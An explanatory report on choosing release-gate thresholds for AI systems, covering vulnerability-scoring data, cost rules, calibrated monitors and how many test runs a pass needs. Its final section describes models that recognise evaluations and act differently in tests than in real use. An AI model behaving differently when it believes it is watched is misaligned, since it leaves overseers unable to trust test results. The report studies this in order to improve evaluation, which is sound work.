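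An OR rule flags a flaw if either score reaches its cut-off. Adding a second score this way never removes a flaw from the list, so it can't increase misses or reduce false alarms. In Pinto's data, adding an EPSS cut-off of 0.5% to a CVSS cut-off of 9 flagged 25 more flaws, 20 of which attackers had exploited. Lowering the CVSS cut-off from 9 to 7 would have caught 66 more exploited flaws but added 10,752 false alarms.

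An AND rule flags a flaw only if both scores reach their cut-offs, so adding a second score can only shorten the list. Adding a minimum CVSS score of 7 to an EPSS cut-off of 0.5% removed eight flaws. Seven of them were exploited, so the severity condition added seven misses and removed only one false alarm.

Pinto suggests "CVSS 9 OR EPSS 0.5%" for organisations that want broad coverage but can't manage the workload of a CVSS cut-off of 7. Pinto calls the loss of recall small, but it would be hard to persuade a security team of that, since the switch raises misses from 26 to 72.

 

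EPSS led less consistently in a newer test. Martinuz and Ceravolo used each score to select 5% of the flaws, 30 days after publication. For 2025, the EPSS list included 16 of the 40 flaws that later joined the catalogue, and the CVSS list included 5. For the first three months of 2026, the EPSS list included 3 of 11 and the CVSS list included 4, though a different way of breaking ties could have reversed that order. In both periods, more than half of the exploited flaws were on neither list.

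One of their cases shows how both scores can change while a team is deciding. A week after its publication in December 2025, the flaw CVE-2025-68613 had a CVSS score of 9.9 from an outside provider and an EPSS score of 3.5%. By day 30, the EPSS score had risen to 63.8%, and the researchers, following their rules, had switched to the NVD's own CVSS score of 8.8. A severity gate set at 9 would have blocked the flaw on day 7 but let it through on day 30 because of that switch. The flaw was added to the catalogue in March 2026.

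EPSS cut-offs also go out of date. Empirical Security's *EPSS*, a post from the company that develops the model, explains that the same cut-off meant a different amount of work in version 4 than in version 3 because the developers had added data on malware. Version 3 was current throughout 2024, when Pinto's flaws appeared, and version 5 came out in June 2026. A team that used the 0.5% cut-off today could get a much longer or shorter list.

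### Why studies disagree about severity

*Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) reports a catch rate of 90% at a severity cut-off of 7, compared with Pinto's 83%. The abstract of its June 2025 version gives severity-based selection a catch rate of only 20%, which seems to contradict both figures.

The 20% probably comes from confusing recall with precision. The introduction to the June version gives a similar figure, "fewer than 20%", for the share of highly rated flaws that attackers exploit, which is a precision. The abstract of the August revision leaves the figure out. Even as a precision, 20% is far above the 0.5% the two researchers measured.

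Their data also differ from Pinto's. They took 28,377 flaws published between April 2022 and April 2023 and counted 90 as exploited because security companies had publicly reported attacks on them. Other researchers have used broader evidence of exploitation, so the results for a CVSS cut-off of 7 vary between studies.

| Source | Evidence of exploitation | Share flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
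| Jacobs and Roytman | Attacks within a year of publication | 42% | 6.2% | 62.7% |
| *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* | Attack attempts in one month | 58% | 3.9% | 82.1% |
| Shimizu and Hashimoto | Security companies' public reports | 57% | 0.5% | 90.0% |
| Pinto | KEV catalogue | 43% | 0.96% | 83.3% |

Shimizu and Hashimoto quote the 3.9% figure for the 2023 work. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports similar results from later attack data, with a precision of about 6% and a recall of 74.6%. Recall therefore stays between about 63% and 90%, while precision varies roughly twelvefold. Precision varies so much because it depends directly on how many flaws the researchers count as exploited. Empirical Security has evidence of attacks on around 12,000 flaws every month, while Pinto had 156 in total.

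A flaw's absence from the KEV catalogue is weak evidence that it is harmless. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* reports attack activity against almost 8,000 flaws in December 2022, and the catalogue covered only 5.9% of them. But the paper's count includes failed attempts, even those against systems that didn't have the flaw, and neither the count nor the catalogue measures harm.

If attackers had really exploited ten times as many flaws in each of Pinto's score ranges as the catalogue lists, the three exchange rates would fall from 566, 163 and 44 to about 56, 15 and 4. The rates would still decline in the same order, but a team relying on the catalogue would think a lenient threshold was a much better trade-off than it was.

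Shimizu and Hashimoto's own rule is further evidence against requiring a high severity score. It selects flaws that are in the KEV catalogue or have an EPSS score of at least 8.8%, then drops those with a CVSS score below 7. The first step caught 85 of the 90 exploited flaws, and the second dropped 8 of those 85. The researchers defend most of these omissions because several of the attacks needed local access or a user's help. They concede that dropping two of the flaws may have been a mistake, including one that an attacker could reach over a network without logging in.

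### How far this applies to AI systems

All of these figures come from decisions about which flaws to patch first in conventional software. There, a flaw that falls below the threshold can wait for the next round of repairs. In a release gate, one finding blocks the whole product. If a release has ten false alarms and a more lenient threshold removes nine of them, the release is still blocked. Because the exchange rate counts findings rather than releases, it can overstate how many delays a team would avoid.

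EPSS is of limited use to the shop with the leaking chatbot. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the model covers more than 318,000 published vulnerabilities, which could include flaws in the software libraries the chatbot uses. The address leak is specific to the shop's assistant and has no public entry, so it has no EPSS score. The shop would have to estimate how often customers might try a different order number.

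The shop's findings may also matter more often than the one in 204 in Pinto's data. Its testers have already made the attack work on the version about to ship, and a customer could trigger the leak with a typing error. Suppose that 10 of the shop's 40 medium findings would harm someone. Raising the threshold from medium to high would then remove 30 false alarms and add 10 misses, or three fewer false alarms for each added miss. A team that used the software figure of 566 would badly misjudge that tradeoff.

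AI failures can cause serious harm without an attacker, as when a chatbot gives self-harm instructions to a distressed user in ordinary use. A catalogue of attacks would not record such failures. To calculate recall for them, a team would need to learn about the harm in another way, such as through user complaints or a review of conversations.

False alarms are harder to count at a release gate than in data on software patches. When one company patches a flaw, the same flaw is still open at other companies, so researchers can see whether attackers use it. But when a developer fixes a flaw in an AI system before release, nobody finds out whether a customer would have come across it, so the developer can only ask reviewers to judge whether the delay was justified.

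A developer can track what happens after it releases models despite low or medium findings. If the medium findings lead to incidents no more often than the low ones, its ratings are probably poor predictors of harm, and moving the threshold between those two levels would trade false alarms for misses at about the same rate as if the ratings were random.

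## How is the blocking level chosen?

A team must decide how much delay it would accept to prevent one incident, even if it has perfect records of its false alarms and misses. The most direct way is to put a price on both the delay and the incident. This works for ordinary flaws but is unreliable for rare disasters, so teams also use fixed limits, limits based on past performance and limits calibrated on labelled examples.

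### Weighing harm against delay

Suppose that a finding has a probability *p* of causing harm if the team releases the product, and that the harm would cost *H*. Blocking the release to fix the flaw costs *C*, which covers developers' time, lost sales and whatever good the new version would have done in the meantime. Releasing has an expected cost of *p* × *H*, while blocking costs *C* for certain. The team should therefore block when

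*p* × *H* > *C*

or, put another way, when *p* is greater than *C* / *H*.

The shop with the customer-service chatbot can apply this rule to two more hypothetical findings. Fixing each one would cause a delay costing £2,000. The first, rated medium, is that the chatbot tells some customers they have 60 days to return goods when they have 30. The second, rated critical, would let an attacker copy the whole customer database, but only if the attacker already controlled a staff account and acted during a rare maintenance window.

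| Finding | Chance of harm | Size of harm | Expected harm | Expected-cost rule | Severity threshold of "high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong returns deadline (medium) | 40% | £20,000 | £8,000 | Block | Release |
| Database copy (critical) | 0.01% | £4,000,000 | £400 | Release | Block |

Both decisions are wrong by this standard because the severity threshold ignores likelihood. The threshold would work better if findings at every severity level were about equally likely to cause harm, since ranking them by severity would then put them in the right order.

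*H* should include harm to customers, even if the shop would never have to pay for it. A company that counts only its own losses will release too much. Only harm that blocking would prevent should count. If the live version of the chatbot already gives the wrong deadline, holding back the new version leaves customers with the same bad advice, so *p* should be the difference between the two versions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls the difference in risk from a chosen baseline "marginal risk", and warns that AI developers choose different baselines, which makes their claims hard to compare.

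The rule can also turn the exchange rates in the previous section into a decision. In the shop's case, raising the threshold from medium to high removed three false alarms for each added miss. Each false alarm removed saves *C*, while each added miss costs *H* instead of the *C* that a block would have cost, an increase of *H* − *C*. The higher threshold is therefore worthwhile only if 3*C* > *H* − *C*, which means a miss must cost less than four times as much as a delay. At the shop's prices, that limit is £8,000.

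This calculation treats each finding as if it caused its own delay, but one delay may be long enough to fix several. If the same £2,000 delay would fix ten low-severity findings, each with a 1% chance of causing £30,000 of harm, the team should block the release because the combined expected harm is £3,000. A severity threshold would let all ten through unless it was set at the bottom of the scale.

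### When nobody knows the probability

The two decisions in the table differ in how much they depend on a good estimate. The returns finding should block the release if its chance of harm is above 10%, so the estimate of 40% could be nearly four times too high without changing the decision. The database finding should block the release if its chance of harm is above 1 in 2,000, and the team estimated 1 in 10,000. A team could learn from complaints whether a mistake happens 10% or 40% of the time, but it would struggle to tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 2,000 for an attack that has never happened.

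The problem is much worse for the most dangerous AI systems. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats limits that state directly how likely and how severe a harm may be as ideal in principle, but describes current estimates of AI risk as highly unreliable. If experts' estimates of the probability of a catastrophe range from one in a million to one in a thousand, the expected harm varies a thousandfold, and a company can probably find a figure in that range to support whichever decision it prefers.

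Other industries set risk limits in advance. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US aviation, where a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. A company that has committed itself to a number can't decide after seeing the results that a higher risk is acceptable. It can still lower its estimate of the risk, though, just as it could lower a severity score by rating an attack as harder to carry out.

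These limits don't answer the objection by themselves, because someone still has to estimate the probability and compare it with one in a billion. A limit on something testers can observe does help, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions.

An application team can similarly list failures that always block a release, whatever their estimated likelihood. The list from Zeloni and colleagues includes exposed personal data, leaked secrets, successful prompt injections (instructions planted in the text that a model reads), forbidden phrases, missing or mismatched source documents and badly formatted output. Badly formatted output is not catastrophic, but a program can check for it with little ambiguity.

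A fixed rule sometimes blocks a release when it shouldn't. If the shop always blocks on possible database theft, it will pay £2,000 to avoid £400 of expected harm, a loss of £1,600. But if the true chance of theft is 1 in 100, releasing has an expected cost of £40,000. A fixed rule protects against bad estimates, and it makes most sense where the harm is very large, the estimate is unreliable and delay is fairly cheap.

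Many industries combine fixed limits with a cost rule. They treat a risk above an upper limit as unacceptable and accept one below a lower limit without further work. Between the two limits, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Safety engineers call this "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In the notation above, the company acts when *k* × *p* × *H* > *C*, where *k* is well above 1. If the shop chose a *k* of 10, the database finding would count as £4,000 and block the release. Critics of ALARP complain that it is vague, and the shop couldn't work out from "grossly disproportionate" whether *k* should be 2 or 100.

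### Limits for particular harms and deployments

One limit rarely suits every product, because the chance and size of harm depend on where people use a system. Koessler and colleagues mention that US oil and gas facilities face stricter risk limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. The same reasoning applies when a chatbot is moved from a shoe shop to a clinic.

Qi and colleagues propose that teams building AI agents set strict caps on catastrophic events and on violations of hard rules, such as using a tool without permission. They also propose a minimum standard for record-keeping, so that someone can check what the agent did. The team then improves usefulness, speed and cost as much as it can within those limits. For privacy, they suggest strictly capping leaks of passwords and other credentials, and grading minor exposure of context by severity. A shop that followed this advice might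 block a release over a single leaked password but tolerate a few replies that unnecessarily mention a customer's last order.

The limits also change as a product gets closer to the public. When a team replays known failures offline, no top-priority case may fail again and no policy test may show a violation. In simulation and red teaming, the caps on catastrophic events, successful attacks and severe leaks apply. During a limited live release, the team watches for unusual behaviour, and the system automatically returns to the old version if the agent breaks a rule. This order is sensible because the team can require perfect results on saved examples with little downside, while the live release can reveal problems that nobody simulated.

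Qi and colleagues write that "many teams" working on safety-critical uses tolerate catastrophic events in fewer than 0.1% of high-risk test scenarios. They name no teams and give no data on what teams do, so the figure is better understood as their own rule of thumb.

The number of catastrophes a 0.1% threshold would allow depends on how often real use resembles the tests, so a team needs to estimate this before adopting the threshold. Suppose an assistant has 10,000 conversations a day. If all of them were as risky as the test scenarios, a 0.1% rate would mean ten catastrophes a day. If only one conversation in 1,000 were that risky, it would mean about one every hundred days. Even that could be far too many for a system that gives medical advice.

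### Limits from past performance

A team can also set the limit somewhat below its system's usual performance, so that the gate stops a release only when something has gone wrong. Maiorano set several limits this way in a four-week study of one company's marketing assistant.

| Measure | Limit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a fault | At least 80% | 12 to 15 points below the usual 92–95% |
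| Context kept across a research conversation | At least 90% | Users nearly always notice when it is lost |
| Response time for 95% of requests | Under 15 seconds | Internal testers gave up on slower replies |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | Near-zero tolerance, with room for borderline queries |
| Answers that cite a source when they need one | At least 80% | Below the usual 88–95% |

The gate promotes a build only if it meets all five limits. If the build misses any of them, the gate applies the 70% threshold from its safety rule to every measure, and either rejects the build ("rolls it back") or holds it.

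Of 38 runs, the gate promoted 36, held none and rolled back 2. The rolled-back builds were the first two in the series. Both cited sources in only 50% of the answers that needed them, below the 56% rejection threshold, but met every other limit. Maiorano then recalculated the decisions with parts of the gate removed. The gate would have promoted all 38 runs without the citation measure, while removing the safety measure changed no decisions.

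The study therefore provides some evidence that a gate can catch a large drop in citations, but it doesn't validate the 95% safety limit. The safety pass rate never fell below 96%, so a limit of 50% would have led to the same decisions. At a limit of 96.5%, the gate would have held 9 of the 36 promoted builds, and at 97.5% it would have held 27. The results don't show whether those holds would have been false alarms or would have prevented harm.

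The team changed the number of safety tests several times, from as few as 13 to as many as 133, and every run with the same number of tests had the same safety pass rate. All nine runs with 59 tests scored 97%, for example, and all eight with 106 tests scored 96%. The score changed with the test set but not with the developers' changes to the assistant, perhaps because the same few tests failed each time. A release gate needs a measure that distinguishes one build from another, and this one did not.

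Maiorano reports that the full gate promoted no severe failures, but this result was almost guaranteed because the severe failures in this comparison are the same two builds that the gate rejected. An independent check would need other evidence of which builds were bad, such as customer complaints, but there were none because the assistant had not yet launched to customers. The study also doesn't test whether engineers make good decisions about builds in the holding zone, because no build landed there.

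Maiorano compared the gate's verdicts on individual responses with those of two people and an LLM judge. Each assessed 60 test cases, of which the gate had failed 20 and passed 40, without seeing its verdicts. The LLM judge agreed with the gate on 63% of the cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that could arise by chance, was only 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement.

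Maiorano attributes the disagreements to the gate and the judge having checked for different things. Of the 20 cases that the gate failed, 16 were too slow and 4 had errors such as a request taking the wrong route through the system. The judge assessed only the text of the replies, and accepted 13 of the 20. This explains most of the disagreements fairly well. The other 9 are more worrying, because the gate passed responses that the judge rejected for their content, including replies that were cut short or named features that don't exist. If the judge was right, the gate missed content faults in 9 of the 40 cases it passed. The two people didn't agree closely with the gate either (kappas of 0.17 and 0.00), or with each other (0.36).

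A more general weakness of limits based on past performance is that they detect changes in performance without testing whether the usual level is acceptable. If the shop's assistant has always leaked an address in 3% of safety tests, it will keep passing a 95% limit as long as that rate holds. Maiorano suggests raising the safety limit to at least 99% for healthcare. That is a judgement about how much harm patients should face, and it can't be derived from a marketing assistant's usual performance.

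### Adding a middle outcome

Like Maiorano's gate, Zeloni and colleagues' design has a middle outcome, manual review. The cost rule can be extended to show when a review is worth having. Let *q* be the probability that a finding is real, *E* the expected harm of releasing it if it is real, *C* the cost of a block and *R* the cost of a review. If reviewers always find out whether the finding is real, then:

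- releasing costs *q* × *E*
- blocking costs *C*
- reviewing costs *R* + *q* × *C*, because the team pays for the review and then blocks only if the finding is real.

Reviewing is cheaper than releasing when *q* is above *R* / (*E* − *C*), and cheaper than blocking when *q* is below 1 − *R* / *C*. For the shop's returns finding, *E* is £8,000 and *C* is £2,000. If a review costs £100, reviewing is the cheapest option when the chance that the finding is real is between 1.7% and 95%. Cheap, accurate reviews justify a wide middle zone, but reviewers make mistakes and run out of time, which is a reason to narrow it.

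When Zeloni and colleagues' gate compares a new version of a system with the old one, it estimates the chance that the new version's true pass rate is more than 3 percentage points lower. By default, it blocks the new version if that chance is 80% or more and sends it to a reviewer if the chance is between 50% and 80%. A stricter setting starts reviews at 40%.

The gate was tested on simulated systems, where it was known which versions were truly worse. The table gives results for the stricter setting with 100 test cases per version. The simple rule promotes a version if its measured pass rate is no more than 3 percentage points below the old version's.

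| True change in pass rate | Promoted | Sent to review | Blocked | Promoted by the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 29.9% | 42.5% | 27.6% | 38.4% |
| None | 70.0% | 25.2% | 4.8% | 76.6% |
| 5 points better | 95.9% | 4.0% | 0.1% | 97.7% |

The gate still promotes three in ten of the worse versions and stops three in ten of the unchanged ones. Starting reviews at 40% instead of 50% reduced unsafe promotions by roughly eight percentage points across the sample sizes tested, and increased false alarms by about as much.

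If most new versions are fine, the same percentage-point change affects more harmless versions than bad ones. Suppose 20 of every 100 versions are worse and the other 80 are unchanged. The stricter setting would then stop about 1.6 more bad versions and send about 6.4 more harmless ones to review, or four needless reviews for each additional bad version stopped. If an incident in production costs more than a few hours of a consultant's time, the cost rule supports the stricter setting, and probably one that starts reviews well below 40%.

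### Calibrating a cut-off on labelled data

Many gates depend on a model that scores each output, and somebody has to choose the score at which an output counts as unsafe. Statistical methods can set this cut-off so that one type of error stays below a stated rate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies two of these methods to a monitor that checks a language model's output as the model writes it. A separate model estimates the probability that the output so far is safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this probability falls below the cut-off.

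To cap misses, the team first collects *n* outputs known to be unsafe. It then tries different cut-offs and counts how many of the unsafe outputs each one misses. A higher cut-off catches more of them but also flags more safe outputs. If *m* is the number missed and *a* is the highest miss rate the team will accept, the method picks the lowest cut-off for which

(*m* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *a*

With 99 labelled leaks and a cap of 5%, the shop could accept a cut-off that missed up to four of them. With only ten labelled leaks, even a cut-off that missed none would give 1/11, or 9%, so the shop couldn't guarantee the 5% cap. To cap false alarms, the team does the same with outputs known to be safe and picks the highest cut-off that meets the condition.

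The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of examples the team might have collected, so an unlucky team may end up with a worse rate. The other method guarantees, with a chosen level of confidence such as 90%, that the rate will stay below the cap. It needs more examples and sets a more cautious cut-off. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) uses this second kind of guarantee to stop AI agents early when their task is likely to fail, while limiting how many successful runs get cut short. With too few examples to support the guarantee, its gate stops no runs. A looser version saves more computing time but can miss its target when the set of examples is small.

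Both methods assume that the labels are correct and that the labelled examples and future outputs are "exchangeable", which roughly means that they come from the same source and could be shuffled together without anyone noticing. The second assumption is hard to meet at a release gate, because a new version of a chatbot may fail in ways unlike the old version's labelled failures, and attackers change their methods once the old ones stop working.

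A cut-off chosen for one scoring model may not give the same false-alarm rate with another. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six small models that decide when an assistant should offer help. The cut-off that kept false alarms at 2% varied more than threefold across the models, so a team that changed models but kept its old cut-off could end up with a false-alarm rate far from 2%.

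Capping one type of error does not limit the other. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests on mathematics problems, the monitor kept misses below the chosen level, but setting a low level led to a high rate of false alarms. That rate was higher for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, than for a model that solved 26%.

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the opposite choice, a cap on false alarms, in a filter for phishing emails. With Claude Sonnet 4 scoring the emails, calibration cut the share of legitimate emails flagged from 4.0% to 0.8%, but the share of phishing emails caught also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%. If 200 of every 10,000 emails were phishing, calibration would remove about 314 false alarms and add about 13 misses, or 25 fewer false alarms for each added miss. By the cost rule, the change is worthwhile if missing a phishing email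 costs less than about 26 times as much as a false alarm, but missing one that steals a company's bank login surely costs more than that.

A better checking model can reduce both false alarms and missed errors, which changing the cut-off can't do. When Schirmer and colleagues allowed false alarms on about 30% of correct mathematics answers, they caught over 90% of the wrong ones with a model trained to check each step. They caught only about half using the writing model's own confidence, which takes almost no extra computation to measure.

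Some judges return only a verdict, with no score to adjust. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) changes the judge's instructions instead. It searches for a prompt that lets through as many harmless requests as possible while keeping the rate of missed attacks certifiably below a cap. The designers still have to choose the cap, based on how bad they think a missed attack would be.

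All four of these calibrated systems decide on single messages or tasks. *LabourCrew* (2026) comes a little closer to a release decision, with a gate that releases or withholds each answer to a question about labour law. Its calibrated cut-off kept wrongly accepted answers within the target rate, while a language model that accepted or rejected each answer directly exceeded that rate. A product team could calibrate a release gate directly only if it had many past releases with reliable labels for which ones did harm, and few teams have these. A team can more easily calibrate the judge that decides what counts as a finding.

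That calibration may not hold for other subjects. Zeloni and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge of whether answers stuck to their source documents, using the same cut-off of 0.8 on 12 public datasets. The correlation between its verdicts and the reference labels ranged from 0.04, which is close to useless, to 0.62. A cheaper judge gave plausible explanations throughout, but given one faithful and one unfaithful answer, it would score the faithful one higher only about 60% of the time.

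The gate doesn't let a new judge model block releases at first. Cases it fails only go to a reviewer until the team has compared its verdicts with human labels from the client's own field. Two people label each case independently, and a serious decision requires at least 100 cases. If the judge does well enough, the team can let it block releases. If the judge model changes, the team has to repeat the comparison before the judge can block releases again.

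## How many test runs does a pass need?

A rule such as "at least 95% of safety tests must pass" applies to the results of one batch of runs. The system's true failure rate, the share of runs that would fail if the team could repeat the test forever, may be higher or lower than the rate in that batch. The same version of the shop's chatbot can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next.

Results vary between runs mainly because a language model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones. The chatbot might refuse 99 times to discuss somebody else's parcel and give out the address on the hundredth. If a second model plays the attacker, it also writes different messages each time, and an LLM judge may grade the same reply differently on two occasions. A team can turn off the random word choice, but if the live chatbot uses it, the team is no longer testing what customers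 will get.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the chatbot leaks an address with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, we can set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

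*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If *n* independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. With 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%, so a system with a failure rate above 1% would produce 300 clean runs less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 1% also depends on what the team had reason to believe before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

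| Clean runs | Upper bound on failure rate | Chance of missing a flaw that appears once in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 97% |
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A single clean run is therefore almost no evidence that a rare failure won't happen, and even 300 runs would probably miss a leak that happens once in 1,000 runs. If customers asked 2,000 similar questions a day, that leak would happen about twice a day.

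A team can also use the rule to find how many clean runs it needs, by dividing 3 by the highest failure rate it would tolerate. Qi and colleagues suggest capping catastrophic events at 0.1%, which would require about 3,000 clean runs in high-risk scenarios. A cap of one in a million would require three million. One failure in *n* runs raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the team would need more runs to meet the same cap. Three thousand runs are practical for a chatbot that answers in seconds, but would take 12,000 hours of running time for an agent that works for four hours on each task.

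### Passing with some failures

Many gates allow a few failures. Suppose a gate passes a system that fails at most 5 of 100 independent runs. The chance of passing is the sum of the chances of getting 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 failures, where the chance of exactly *k* failures is

C(100, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(100 − *k*)

and C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* runs fail. A system with a true failure rate of 3% passes 92% of the time, one at 5% passes 62% of the time, and one at 8% passes 18% of the time. If the team really wants to keep out anything above 5%, this gate will still let through nearly one in five of the systems that fail 8% of the time.

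These mistakes happen because a batch of 100 runs is small. When the true rate is 5%, the measured rate typically differs from it by about 2 percentage points. The team needs four times as many runs to halve that error.

A stricter rule requires the upper bound, rather than the measured rate, to be below 5%. A system with five failures in 100 runs would no longer pass, because its 95% upper bound is about 10%. The team could allow only one failure in 100, and an acceptable system with a 3% failure rate would pass only 19% of the time. With 1,000 runs, the team could allow 38 failures, and that system would pass about 94% of the time. With few runs, a team has to accept either many false alarms or many misses, but running more tests reduces both.

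### False alarms from many tests

More runs of one test make its result more reliable, but adding more tests that can each block a release has a cost. Suppose a gate has 500 tests and blocks on any failure. Each test wrongly fails 0.1% of the time, perhaps because the grader misreads a harmless reply. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999^500 = 39%

If a release must pass 500 tests and each wrongly fails once in 1,000 runs, about two in five harmless releases would be blocked. To bring that down to 5%, each test could wrongly fail only about once in 10,000 runs. Raising the severity threshold also helps, because fewer tests can then block a release. If only 100 of the 500 tests look for flaws severe enough to block it, about 10% of harmless releases would be blocked, even at the original error rate.

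These figures assume that the mistakes are independent. If one LLM judge grades all 500 tests and the same odd phrase confuses it each time, fewer releases will have false failures, but each of those releases may have dozens.

### Why rerunning until the gate passes defeats it

Developers who suspect a false alarm will want to rerun the test. That is reasonable if the test software crashed, but dangerous if the model's answers vary between runs. Suppose a chatbot leaks an address in 30% of attempts. If the gate blocks only after two leaks in a row, the chance of a block falls from 30% to 9%.

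Checking the saved record works better than rerunning the test. If the reply contains a real customer's address, the leak happened, even if a second run is clean. If the address belongs to nobody, the grader was wrong and the team can dismiss the finding without another run. A severe failure confirmed this way should block the release, however many clean runs follow.

When a system fails a gate based on a failure rate and is retested, the result depends on whether the first batch still counts. The table uses the earlier gate, which allows 5 failures in 100 runs. Under the pooled rule, a system that fails the first batch gets one more batch of 100, and it passes if the two batches contain no more than 10 failures in total. Under the other two rules, the team discards each failed batch and runs another.

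| True failure rate | One batch | Pooled retest | Up to two batches, keep any pass | Up to five batches, keep any pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 92% | 98% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 62% | 72% | 85% | 99% |
| 8% | 18% | 20% | 33% | 63% |

The pooled retest prevents most of the false alarms for the 3% system but barely helps the 8% system. Discarding failed batches helps both, and with enough attempts, any system that doesn't fail every time will pass. This happens whether the developers intend to cheat or believe that each failure was bad luck.

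A retest policy must set the number of reruns before anyone sees the results and count every valid run. If the developers change the system, they can start a new count for the new version. They should test it on new prompts as well as the one that caused the failure, because a fix may block one wording of an attack but not others.

### Stopping early

Checking results as they arrive can cause the same problem. A system that fails 8% of the time has a 52% chance of failing no more than once in its first 20 runs. A team that planned 100 runs but stopped as soon as the observed failure rate was 5% or less would often stop by then.

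Sequential testing lets a team stop early without raising its error rates, because the stopping rule accounts for checking the results repeatedly. One method, the sequential probability ratio test, compares two possible failure rates. Suppose the team wants to pass systems that fail 3% of runs and block those that fail 8%. It starts with a score of 1. A failure is 2.67 times as likely from the worse system (0.08 / 0.03), so each failure multiplies the score by 2.67. Each clean run multiplies it by 0.92 / 0.97, or about 0.95. The team passes the system if the score falls below 1/19 and blocks it if the score rises above 19. These limits keep the chance of blocking a 3% system to about 5%, and likewise the chance of passing an 8% system.

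Under this rule, a system passes after 56 clean runs in a row and is blocked if it fails a fourth time within the first 22 runs. A system with a failure rate of 3% or 8% needs between 100 and 130 runs on average, compared with about 210 for a fixed batch with the same error rates. Systems with failure rates between those two take longer. The saving matters most for slow, expensive agent tests, but passing under this rule doesn't show that a severe failure is extremely rare. To show that, the team would have to put much lower failure rates into the formula and would again need thousands of runs.

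### Repeated prompts and determined attackers

This arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. In tests of language models, the runs are often not independent. Suppose the shop's 300 clean runs came from 30 prompts, each repeated ten times. If a given prompt either always causes a leak or never does, the repeats add no information, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 1%.

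Usually the truth is somewhere between. If each prompt gets *m* runs and *r* is the correlation between two runs of the same prompt, the number of independent runs that *n* runs are worth is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the shop's 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent runs, which gives a bound of about 5.5%. A team with a fixed budget should therefore usually add prompts rather than repeats, especially if its scores barely change between runs, as with the safety pass rate in Maiorano's 38-run study. New prompts help less if they reword old ones, because 300 ways to ask about a parcel don't test whether the chatbot can be talked into paying a refund.

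Attackers break the second assumption. A failure rate of one in 1,000 applies to the testers' mix of prompts, which an attacker has no reason to use. Someone who tries 3,000 variations has a 95% chance of finding a flaw that appears once in 1,000 attempts, and can then reuse the wording that worked. If it works every time, the model's failure rate against that attacker is 100%. The rule of three is much more useful for accidents, such as a customer mistyping an order number, than for deliberate attacks.

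### When the model recognises the test

More runs can't correct for a model that behaves differently in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) calls this problem "eval-awareness". According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI says that each generation of its models is better at spotting tests. The models notice inconsistent replies from simulated tools, artificial data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. A test that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. OpenAI warns that eval-awareness could lead it to overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in real use.

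In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that a model will behave well only while it believes someone is testing it. Infobae reports that the test measured whether an agent respects warnings, and that the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A release gate that relied on this test would have exaggerated the problem and might have raised false alarms.

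The models' written reasoning suggests why. They mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. Their guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where they guessed that they should resist malicious planted instructions. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it.

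Those two percentages alone don't show that the guess caused the behaviour, since the purpose may have been clearer in easier cases. But Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment in which telling the agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, while naming the right or wrong objective changed its performance substantially, in opposite directions. This is fairly good evidence that the guess matters. The size of the gap is less certain, because the researchers could only roughly match tests to real cases and had only six models.

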